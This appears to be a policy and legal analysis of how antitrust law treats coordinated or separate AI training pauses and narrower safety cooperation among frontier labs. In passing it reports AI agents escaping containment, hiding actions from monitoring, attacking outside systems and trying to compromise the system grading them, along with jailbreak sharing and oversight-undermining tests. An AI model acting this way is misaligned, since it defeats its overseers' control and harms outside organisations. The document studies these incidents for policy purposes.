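Anthropic has argued that a company that pauses alone achieves little. Felstead quotes its research institute, which wrote in June that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is". Someone else would build the next model, perhaps less carefully, and the pause would not produce the wider deliberation that the institute thinks the world is missing.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to show the effect of one company stopping. Suppose AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and 60 percent if a rival does. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall chance is 70 percent. If Anthropic stops for good, it falls to 60 percent. This reasoning depends on Anthropic being the more careful company, which every laboratory can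 assume about itself. A pause of a few weeks is also much less drastic than stopping for good.

Anthropic has acted on this argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules it follows as its models become more dangerous, used to require it to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it weakened that commitment. Under the new wording, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it may continue if it falls behind.

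This is probably the signatories' best evidence against separate policies. Seven months before anyone sued it, a company known for caution gave up a promise to pause, so winning this case can't have been its motive. The change also fits the claim that competition makes such promises hard to keep. The plaintiffs would answer that the same company still delayed its next model nine months later. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the laboratories caused the race themselves because they never pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

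### How much delay separate pauses could produce

Separate pauses can delay the frontier more than Anthropic's argument suggests, provided every close rival takes one. Suppose two laboratories are equally advanced and progress at the same pace. Laboratory A stops for six weeks while B continues, and then B stops for six weeks while A catches up. After twelve weeks, both are where they would have been after six without pauses, so the frontier is six weeks late, just as if both had stopped for the first six weeks. Before the twelve weeks are up, taking turns delays the frontier less than a joint pause would. At the halfway point, B has made six weeks of progress, whereas a joint pause would have left both laboratories where they started.

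If laboratories are equally advanced, then, the eventual delay equals the shortest total pause that any of them takes. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days in 2026 total about three and a half weeks, and Anthropic's delay to pretraining is at least six weeks. If these were the only two frontier laboratories, and their pauses had stopped all progress, they would have delayed the frontier by about three and a half weeks. The real delay must be shorter, since both companies continued other research. It could be zero if Google or SpaceXAI was equally advanced and never paused. Elon Musk has said that research is unlikely to slow, which gives little reason to expect SpaceXAI to pause in turn.

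However, Meta could limit the delay from a joint pause by the four defendants to about two months. Separate policies could match that if each defendant stopped for a total of two months. OpenAI has stopped for nearly half that long on its own, and Anthropic for about three quarters. This leakage therefore makes a joint pause easier to match with separate policies.

The signatories would reply that no company can count on the other three to pause. A laboratory that stops first has to trust the leader to stop later, after the leader has gained customers and perhaps new investors. If one refuses, the others have fallen behind for nothing. A plaintiff could not meet the Ninth Circuit's standard just by describing four separate pauses that would add up to a joint one. She would need evidence that Google and SpaceXAI would pause on their own, and the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show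 that.

### Whether outsiders can check a lone pause

Anthropic is the only source for when it planned to start pretraining and when it will start. Under StanislavKrym's post, another reader asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third reader thinks an employee would expose a fake pause.

techtrenches.dev notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, so even this sceptical site believes that the company postponed something. But nobody outside the company can tell how much later the model will arrive than it otherwise would have. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and has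 not promised to publish a log.

OpenAI's autumn pause had a similar problem. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. During those three weeks, a rival that relied on its announcements could have believed that OpenAI was still paused. Outside reviewers have had some access. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

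METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic starting in August, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the laboratories for admitting evaluators but thinks they have not delivered the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

A court could learn more than a rival about whether OpenAI's pauses were real, because plaintiffs in a lawsuit can demand internal schedules and computing records and compare them with what the company announced. But a rival needs this information when it decides whether it can risk stopping.

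A formal agreement might make it possible to verify that each company has paused, since its members could require inspections. But signing a contract would not by itself let four companies see into one another's data centres. Outsiders can also check separate pauses if each company hires its own evaluator. The signatories should therefore claim verification as an advantage of their agreement only if the agreement provides for it.

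### Four goals, taken separately

Separate policies are most effective at preventing accidents with the signatories' own models. OpenAI can stop running a dangerous agent whether or not Google does the same, and it has done so twice. The signatories could argue that OpenAI would have paused for longer if its rivals had also stopped, but they would need documents showing that competition led it to restart too early. OpenAI has publicly said that it restarted after testing and repairs.

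**Delaying the date when anyone has a dangerous capability.** A company that pauses alone can delay this date by no more than its lead over the nearest rival that continues at the normal pace. If that lead is two weeks, a six-month lone pause delays the frontier by two weeks, while a joint pause that leaves out only Meta among the close rivals delays it by two months. The lone pause achieves only a quarter of the delay, so it isn't virtually as effective. If the signatories can prove that the extra delay matters, this goal gives them a reason to agree on a joint pause.

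When one company pauses alone, its safety researchers can still use the time well. Anthropic can move 100 people to safety projects without an agreement, and other laboratories can learn from whatever they publish. Defenders depend more on what rivals do, because a lone pause gives them time only until another company releases a similar model. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, which gave software owners time to repair flaws that the model could find. If a rival had been ready to release an equally capable model in April, a joint hold until June would have given them two more months.

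A separate company policy leaves the pressure to cut corners in place, and may increase it if the company falls behind. The plaintiffs would probably not try to prove otherwise. They could argue instead that the goal of removing this pressure treats competition itself as the problem, which the Supreme Court refused to do in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Removing the pressure is therefore the goal that most clearly needs an agreement, but also the one a court is least likely to accept.

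### Whether commercial incentives are enough

If Mark Zuckerberg is right that nobody will buy a dangerous product, laboratories already have to be careful to keep their customers. David Sacks doubts the danger itself. According to Albergotti, he sees AI improving gradually in a competitive market and thinks the predictions of catastrophe have proved wrong. On either view, a laboratory that wants more time can take it, and an agreement would add only protection from competition.

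Amodei partly agrees about incentives. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices attract good researchers and rivals copy the practices to compete for staff. He says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. If this works, safety practices spread without any agreement. Customers may also reward companies that act on principle. Axios reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after refusing to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

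Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence that investors did not punish the company for the delay, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day and the prospectus had already mentioned the delay. Still, the rise would be awkward for the signatories if they argued in court that the market makes it unaffordable for a company to pause alone.

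The main reply to Zuckerberg and Sacks is that competition discourages laboratories from slowing down alone, as acknowledged in the July 2026 statement that the *Buist* plaintiffs cite. Incentives also work poorly for people who are not customers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and an organisation that never bought from OpenAI can't protect itself by choosing a safer supplier. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, concedes that self-regulation by the big technology companies can't be "a complete solution". But he was arguing for legislation, and his remark applies equally to four large technology companies regulating themselves by agreement.

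### How each side could use the pauses

Before a court compares alternatives, the *Buist* plaintiffs must prove that an agreement exists, and the companies' separate pauses are relevant to that too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy claim needs facts that suggest an agreement, because similar behaviour alone is not enough. The defendants can point out that OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's September essay and that both of its pauses followed specific failures. Anthropic slowed at another time, for longer and for a different reason. It also released Opus 5.5 while OpenAI was dealing with its escaped agent, which would be unusual for a company that had agreed to slow down.

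The plaintiffs could rely on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films after the first run. The distributors largely did so. The Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with each other, despite having no direct evidence of it, partly because a distributor that acted alone risked losing business. Amodei's essay was also an invitation that every rival could see. On 30 November, the day he published its sequel, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The plaintiffs would cite this alongside the weeks of joint work that OpenAI's policy chief had confirmed, although publishing similar opinions on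 the same day is not an agreement to delay a model.

Under *Interstate Circuit*, if the defendants persuade the court that no sensible company would pause alone, any later pauses that happen close together will look more like the result of an agreement. If they instead show that each company had its own good reasons to pause, they weaken the conspiracy claim but help the plaintiffs prove that separate action was available.

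Suppose the four companies later signed a formal six-month pause. They could cite the short pauses of 2026 as proof that competition had kept each company from stopping long enough. The plaintiffs would respond that OpenAI needed only 11 days to repair its systems in September, and ask why the four needed six months. The plaintiffs would also ask the court to subtract any delay that the companies would have accepted alone. If each would have stopped for six weeks anyway, and outsiders limit the joint pause to two months of delay, the agreement adds only about two weeks.

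## Narrower agreements as the alternative

Rival laboratories can also cooperate on safety while they all keep developing models. The three taxi firms could share what caused their crashes, or agree on a single test for tiredness, and each owner would still decide who drives after midnight. For the *Buist* plaintiffs, an agreement like this avoids the main weaknesses of regulation and separate pauses, because it doesn't depend on Congress and no company has to slow down in the hope that its rivals will follow. Several such agreements already exist.

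### Seven agreements, from least to most restrictive

| Agreement | What the companies promise | What each still decides | Safety given up, compared with a full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and vulnerabilities | To report accidents, attacks and flaws to one another | Everything about its own models | All the delay, and any check on what a company leaves out |
| Testing one another's models | To give rivals access for tests | Whether to act on the results | All the delay, and a bad result may come too late |
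| Embedded evaluators | To let an outside team watch their work | Whether to follow the team's advice | All the delay, since evaluators can report but not stop work |
| Common test standards | To run the same tests and report results in the same way | What to do about a bad result | All the delay, unless a bad result persuades a company to stop |
| Shared auditor with a trigger | To stop work on similar models when any member's model fails | Everything, until a model fails | Protection from dangers that the tests miss |
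| Pause on one activity | To stop, for example, using AI to run AI research | Other research, training and releases | Some of the delay, because progress slows but continues |
| Full pause | To stop training or releasing more capable models | Sales of existing models, and safety research | None |

The table's order is approximate. For example, a shared auditor could restrict companies more than a pause on one activity would if models often fail its tests. In the table, admitting evaluators means that companies promise one another to do so, because a company that admits them by its own choice has made no agreement with its rivals.

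Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while "independently determining our development timelines". Information sharing, testing, evaluators and common standards are all closer to the second promise, which is legally safer. Felstead thinks exchanging incident reports or testing one another's models is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Subscribers would also find it hard to prove harm. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers said Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without the agreements. Subscribers who sued over shared incident reports would likewise need evidence that the sharing had kept a better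 model off the market.

### Sharing what went wrong

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about the dangers of their most advanced models. This covers flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum settled its scope with the companies' lawyers (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, but it gives no numbers.

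Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the four *Buist* defendants paused, Meta would do more than any other non-participant to limit the effect of the pause, and it is already part of the Forum's agreement. SpaceXAI, one of the four defendants, is not a Forum member.

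Sharing can stop one company's accident from happening again at another. OpenAI's agent escaped through a gap in a network filter in September, and any laboratory with a similar filter could check its own as soon as it heard about the escape. The Forum has published little about how the sharing works, and a member can keep an embarrassing incident to itself, so it is hard to know how often sharing prevents a repeat. Some secrecy is still useful, because a flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it before it is repaired. GLM-5.3, for example, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

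Developers can also report to the government. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes a company briefing an agency on a new capability or on early results from its own tests, and asks for clearer protection for voluntary sharing. A confidential briefing doesn't reveal a company's plans to rivals, so it raises less antitrust concern than reporting to them directly.

### Testing one another's models

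In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. With some of the models' usual external safeguards switched off, the researchers looked for excessive flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine human oversight.

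Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned in the companies' joint tests. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often helped with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reports that both companies found that models trained to reason before answering resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

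The companies found real faults in each other's products without restricting anyone's output. But they published the results on 27 August, after customers had been using the models for months, and OpenAI (2025) noted that it had already launched GPT-5. The exercise did not oblige either company to withdraw a model that did badly.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why the companies tested only released models. That could matter in court, where the signatories might say that they had already tried sharing information and testing one another's models, and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face anyway. The plaintiffs would answer that about 95 percent of those agents ran an internal research model, which the 2025 exercise would not have covered. On that view, the laboratories have not yet tried cross-testing where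 it is most needed.

A rival given access to an unreleased model for testing may be able to infer commercially sensitive information, such as when its developer plans to release it. Teams in the model presented in *Racing to the Precipice* also sometimes take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. An independent tester, which could be a government body, could reduce both problems by telling rivals only whether a model had passed. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary by aicentral, reports that the Commerce Department's testing institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release.

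### Evaluators and common standards

Embedded evaluators can examine a company's models and how it trains and contains them. Amodei compared these evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while evaluators have only the access the company grants. Anthropic pledged in September to admit evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, but Anthropic later redacted much of what METR had found most informative.

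The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside evaluation to more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the accord fits on one page and that Trump described the approach as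 "self-policing".

The accord is useful to the *Buist* plaintiffs because all four defendants signed it within two weeks of the lawsuit, Meta signed it too, and every signatory still chooses its own release dates. Its weakness as a safety measure is that signatories promise only that their own staff will deal with any dangerous fault an auditor finds.

The president's signature may not make the companies' meetings lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that official knowledge, or even tacit approval, gave them no immunity.

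If the meetings produced common tests, customers could compare the safety of different models, which they can hardly do now. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns under existing antitrust law. aicentral objects that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass. That influence matters less to smaller developers if nobody has to stop after failing, unless cloud providers or customers start requiring a pass.

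### Carmakers who agreed not to do better

Technical cooperation can also make products less safe. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, an injected liquid that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use.

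In its *Car Emissions* decision of July 2021, the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and had colluded to avoid competing on it. Each could be confident that the others would not exceed the legal minimum and make it look bad. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests.

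The Commission accepted some of the cooperation. It told the companies they could standardise the opening for filling the AdBlue tank, discuss AdBlue quality standards, and jointly develop software to control the dose.

AI laboratories could make much the same distinction. A common method of measuring whether agents escape their test environments would be like the standard filler opening, because each laboratory would still decide how secure to be. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. If laboratories agreed that none of them needed to use more than that for monitoring, they would be doing what the carmakers did with their tanks. A safer agreement would set a minimum that every company was free to exceed, and the companies would not discuss plans to exceed it at their meetings.

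In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing the controls. The companies settled without admitting the accusation was true. A plaintiff who proposes joint safety research should therefore expect the signatories to point out that such research can also suppress competition.

### When a failed test stops everyone

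*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the best-known proposal for adding a duty to stop. When one developer's model fails a test, every participating company stops work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

Felstead thinks a contract between the laboratories is the riskiest way to do this, and that a shared auditor is less risky. Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which the law requires the pauses, and that creates no antitrust problem.

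A shared auditor poses a problem because each laboratory must also promise to stop when another company's model fails. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor who applies objective tests and has no discretion over the result would give the laboratories at least a colourable argument for review under the rule of reason. Short holds after a failed test are also the easiest pauses to defend as ancillary to joint testing.

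Courts have recently disagreed about rivals that deal with one another only through a common supplier. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas casino hotels that used the same pricing software, but in July 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived a similar claim against hotels in Atlantic City. According to Legal 500, the Atlantic City hotels allegedly knew their competitors were also giving the software private data, and largely followed its recommendations.

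The Ninth Circuit's decision would carry more weight in *Buist*, but it may help the laboratories less than it first appears, because the Las Vegas hotels were free to reject the software's prices, while a laboratory that had promised to stop could not ignore the auditor.

Outsiders do less damage to a triggered pause because it can be short. If Meta is two months behind and keeps to its normal pace, a pause by the four defendants delays the frontier day for day for the first two months. OpenAI repaired its systems in 11 days in September, and a joint stop of that length would end well before Meta caught up. However, frequent stops would use up the lead, and a fault that took six months to repair would cause as much leakage as any other six-month pause. Triggered pauses also require tests that work, and during the July attack OpenAI's agents tried to compromise the system grading them.

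OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead regards the promise to stop competing, on its own, as unilateral. Assistance would presumably need the other developer's consent, so carrying out the whole promise might create an unlawful agreement to restrict output. Carrying it out would also restrict competition more than a temporary pause does, because one of the main rivals would drop out. OpenAI has not said how it would decide whether a project qualified.

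### Pausing only AI-run research

The laboratories could instead stop only the activity that most worries Amodei, using AI systems to build their successors. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small version of this, which it adopted on its own.

Suppose that help from AI doubles the signatories' pace, and that they agree to do without it for six months. They would make three months of normal progress instead of six. If outsiders keep to the normal pace, the results compare with a full six-month pause as follows:

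| Nearest outsider's lag | Agreement | Delay to the world's best capability | Signatories at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Full pause | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| 2 months | No AI-run research | 2 months | 1 month behind |
| 4 months | Full pause | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 4 months | No AI-run research | 3 months | 1 month ahead |
| 8 months | Full pause | 6 months | 2 months ahead |
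| 8 months | No AI-run research | 3 months | 5 months ahead |

If Meta stays outside and is two months behind, the narrower agreement produces as much delay as the full pause, and subscribers keep receiving better models from the signatories. Hemphill would call that a dominant alternative. The full pause has a clear advantage only when the nearest outsider is far behind. Leakage therefore helps the plaintiffs propose a narrower agreement, just as it helps them propose a shorter pause.

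The assumption that AI doubles the signatories' pace has some support from METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in November as a year earlier, although independent tests had shown no acceleration by August. If AI adds only a fifth to their pace, not using it for six months delays the frontier by one month, and the narrower agreement no longer matches the full pause, even with Meta outside.

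Enforcement would be difficult too. An engineer who asks Claude to correct the code for a training run is using AI to build AI, and the companies would have to agree on how much of this to allow. They would still be rivals agreeing to innovate more slowly, so a court might condemn the narrower agreement per se along with the full one.

### Legal protection and its limits

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, their statement covered technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not competitively sensitive information about prices, output or strategic plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information for cybersecurity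 purposes. Congress set the Act to expire, so a laboratory relying on it would need to check that it had been renewed.

These protections fit reports of jailbreaks or how an agent escaped fairly well, but they don't fit agreements about when to train or release a model. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption for companies that share information or assistance to reduce "a frontier model risk". The draft would still let the agencies seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct.

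The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could protect more of the joint testing. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, which can include experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead concludes that joint design of safety tests would probably qualify. Courts must also consider worldwide capacity, where appropriate, when they define the market, which could help the laboratories count DeepSeek and other foreign outsiders as competitors.

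The Act protects only companies that make or perform a contract, so it may not cover informal cooperation. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a member's products, which rules out a joint delay to releases. It also excludes restrictions on a member's other research, except those reasonably required to stop members from misappropriating what others contribute. A brief hold that protects a laboratory after it has reported a failed test might fit that exception, but a six-month pause would not. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the Act to allow safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

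A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even after sending a favourable letter, it can change its mind. Felstead thinks laboratories may have avoided requesting letters because they feared the department would decline to answer, which would add to their uncertainty and might lead to an investigation. Two of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce nevertheless preferred such guidance to an exemption, and one of them hoped for prompt replies.

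On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that nobody had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI. The plaintiffs would want to know whether the companies had sought a review of a defined testing scheme before asking for the broad exemption that Law360 reported.

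Guidance and review letters do not bind private plaintiffs, although Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer stronger protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it may shield companies from antitrust liability when they carry out those agreements. In principle it could cover a pause as well as joint testing, but only if the president wanted a pause.

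### Which goals need a duty to stop

Testing without a duty to stop does most to prevent accidents with the signatories' own models. A laboratory that learns its agents can escape has good reasons to fix the fault, and OpenAI stopped work to do so twice in 2026 without a promise from anyone. A duty to stop would help only if a laboratory saw a bad result and carried on. Lawfare argued in April that this is likely, because laboratories will keep sacrificing safety at the margin until they can lawfully coordinate. The plaintiffs could propose that an independent tester publish every failure, so that customers and regulators would know about any company that ignored one.

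If the goal is to delay a dangerous capability, testing alone does almost nothing. A court following the Ninth Circuit could not find testing virtually as effective as a pause that produces two months of delay. The plaintiffs would have to propose a triggered pause or a limit on AI-run research, and either would expose the companies to some of the same legal risk as the pause being challenged.

Sharing saves safety researchers from duplicating work. If four laboratories would each spend three months on the same containment problem, letting one of them solve it could save nine months of combined effort. For people who defend computer systems, early access to a new model may partly substitute for a pause. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a consortium access to Mythos Preview so its members can look for flaws in critical infrastructure. They can start repairs before the public has the model,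 and no rival has to agree to hold back its own. Even this carries antitrust risk, since a ProMarket analysis cited by aicentral argues that the consortium could itself violate Section 1.

Shared safety tests would only slightly relieve the pressure to cut corners. Customers who could see which model was safer might reward a careful developer, but a company that stopped to fix its model would still lose time to its rivals. That may not matter legally, because a court is unlikely to accept relief from competition as a goal.

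Outsiders weaken all these narrower benefits less than they weaken a pause. Once OpenAI has repaired its network filter, the repair works regardless of what DeepSeek trains. Signatories that do not pause also keep most of their lead, although outsiders that spend nothing on monitoring may gain some ground. Outsiders also have less reason to stay out of narrower agreements, as Meta's membership of the Forum and its signature on the accord suggest.

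One existing form of cooperation could slow outsiders down without the participants pausing anything themselves. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions reports from April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, declined to comment on the arrangement but said his team was monitoring collaboration among AI companies.

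Testing at Anthropic does not by itself make a Chinese or open-weight model safer, but non-signatories can use safety methods that the signatories publish. A Chinese laboratory that would never join a Western pause might still adopt a better way to contain its agents, since it has as much reason as OpenAI to keep them under control.

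## A worked assessment of a six-month pause by four laboratories

In this hypothetical contract, four American AI laboratories promise not to train any model more capable than today's best between 1 February and 31 July. They may keep selling their current models, running them internally and doing safety research. Chinese laboratories, open-weight developers and one large American company continue as before. The signatories resemble the *Buist* defendants and the American outsider resembles Meta, so published figures about those companies can be used in place of direct evidence.

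Suppose subscribers sue in a federal court in California, the judge applies the rule of reason, and the subscribers prove that the contract delays better models. In Versions A and B, the laboratories defend this contract with different safety goals. Version C is a narrower contract.

The judge would have to combine rules of law with measurements and a good deal of guesswork, so each entry in the comparison tables is marked L for a rule of law, M for a measurement or arithmetic based on one, or J for a judgement that another judge might make differently. Cost means the cost to the signatories, because the Ninth Circuit expects an alternative to work without costing much more.

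### Version A: delaying dangerous capability worldwide

The signatories say they want to delay the date when anyone has a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. The American company is the nearest outsider. Benchmark scores suggest that it is about two months behind, but the true lag could be anywhere from zero to five months. If it works at between half and all of the frontier's normal pace, the delay formula gives these results:

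| American outsider's lag | Its speed during the pause | Delay to the world's best capability | Signatories at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Normal | None | 6 months behind |
| 0 months | Half | 3 months | 3 months behind |
| 2 months | Normal | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| 2 months | Half | 5 months | 1 month behind |
| 5 months | Normal | 5 months | 1 month behind |
| 5 months | Half | 6 months | 2 months ahead |

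These values allow any delay from zero to six months, but some delays are more likely than others. The usual reason to expect outsiders to slow down is a shortage of chips, but the American company can buy chips freely. thezvi doubts that Chinese laboratories would push the frontier far by themselves. If he is right, they matter less to the calculation, but the American company still limits the delay to about two months. A judge could therefore find that the pause probably causes some delay, but the signatories would not have proved a delay of six months.

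Anthropic's own writing would help the subscribers. Felstead quotes the company's view that a meaningful pause would involve "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". The invented contract has signatories in only one country. The signatories could set a less ambitious goal by borrowing a definition from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which allows for pacing within a single jurisdiction. Chinese progress would no longer count against the pause. But the nearest non-signatory is American, so the delay would still be about two months.

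Even if the signatories prove that the pause causes a delay, they also face a legal problem. Under the agencies' withdrawn 2000 guidelines, a benefit counted only if it did "not arise from anticompetitive reductions in output or service", a passage quoted in the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026). Version A makes the world safer only by reducing output, since the safety benefit comes from better models arriving later. Together with *Professional Engineers*, this rule probably defeats Version A at the second step. The Institute would have the judge condemn the contract at that point, without considering alternatives.

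If the judge accepted two months of delay as a legitimate benefit, the subscribers could propose several alternatives, one of which comes from a lawsuit in a California state court. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in November. The non-profits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models because, they say, the companies are endangering public health in breach of California's unfair competition law.

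| Alternative | How effective | Cost | How much less restrictive | Who must prove it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-month pause | Two months of delay, the same as the contract (M) | None, and the signatories end level with the outsider (M) | Training restarts four months sooner (M) | Subscribers (L) | Subscribers win if the lag is about two months (J) |
| The same pause, ending when an outsider catches up | The same delay as the contract if the outsider keeps to the normal pace (M) | Someone must track the outsider (J) | Substantially, if the outsider is close (J) | Subscribers (L) | Subscribers probably win (J) |
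| A federal pause for all US developers | Four to six months (M), if Congress acts in time (J) | Lobbying that may fail (J) | Doubtful, since customers also lose the American outsider's new models (J) | Subscribers (L) | Fails as unavailable (J) |
| A court order like the one the non-profits want | Similar to a federal pause, if they win in time (J) | Signatories lose releases as well as training (J) | More restrictive than the contract (J) | Subscribers (L) | Fails (J) |
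| Four separate pauses | Up to two months if all four stop, and much less if one refuses (M) | The first to stop may lose customers (J) | Much less, because there is no agreement (L) | Subscribers (L) | Fails without evidence about all four (J) |
| Six months without AI-run research | One to two months, depending on how much AI speeds up the work (M) | Hard to police (J) | Other training continues (J) | Subscribers (L) | Could go either way (J) |
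| Sharing incidents and joint testing | Almost no delay (J) | Small (J) | Much less, because all training continues (J) | Subscribers (L) | Fails (J) |

The signatories could object that they didn't know the lag when they signed, and that a two-month pause would give up three months of possible delay if the lag turned out to be five months. An exit clause that ends the pause when the outsider catches up would answer this objection. If the outsider works at the normal pace, a pause with this clause produces two months of delay if the lag is two months and five if it is five. A fixed six-month pause does no better in either case.

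The signatories' best reply is that the outsider would slow down after catching up, because it would have nobody left to copy. If the American company started two months behind and dropped to half the normal pace once it caught up, the fixed pause would produce four months of delay and the exit clause only two. The subscribers have to prove that their alternative works about as well, so doubt on this point helps the signatories. But nobody has seen what outsiders do when the frontier stops advancing, and a judge may not give much weight to an untested prediction that supports the signatories' case for the longest pause.

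### Version B: preventing accidents in the signatories' own laboratories

Suppose the signatories had said from the start that they wanted to stop their own agents from attacking outside systems. The outsider's lag and speed would then not affect the assessment, because its training cannot cause an escape from a signatory's computers.

The judge would look instead at what causes accidents, and the invented contract's ban on training addresses only some of the causes. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of models that OpenAI had already trained. The contract would not have stopped that test, because it lets signatories keep running such models. OpenAI's September escape happened during a training run, so the contract might have prevented it.

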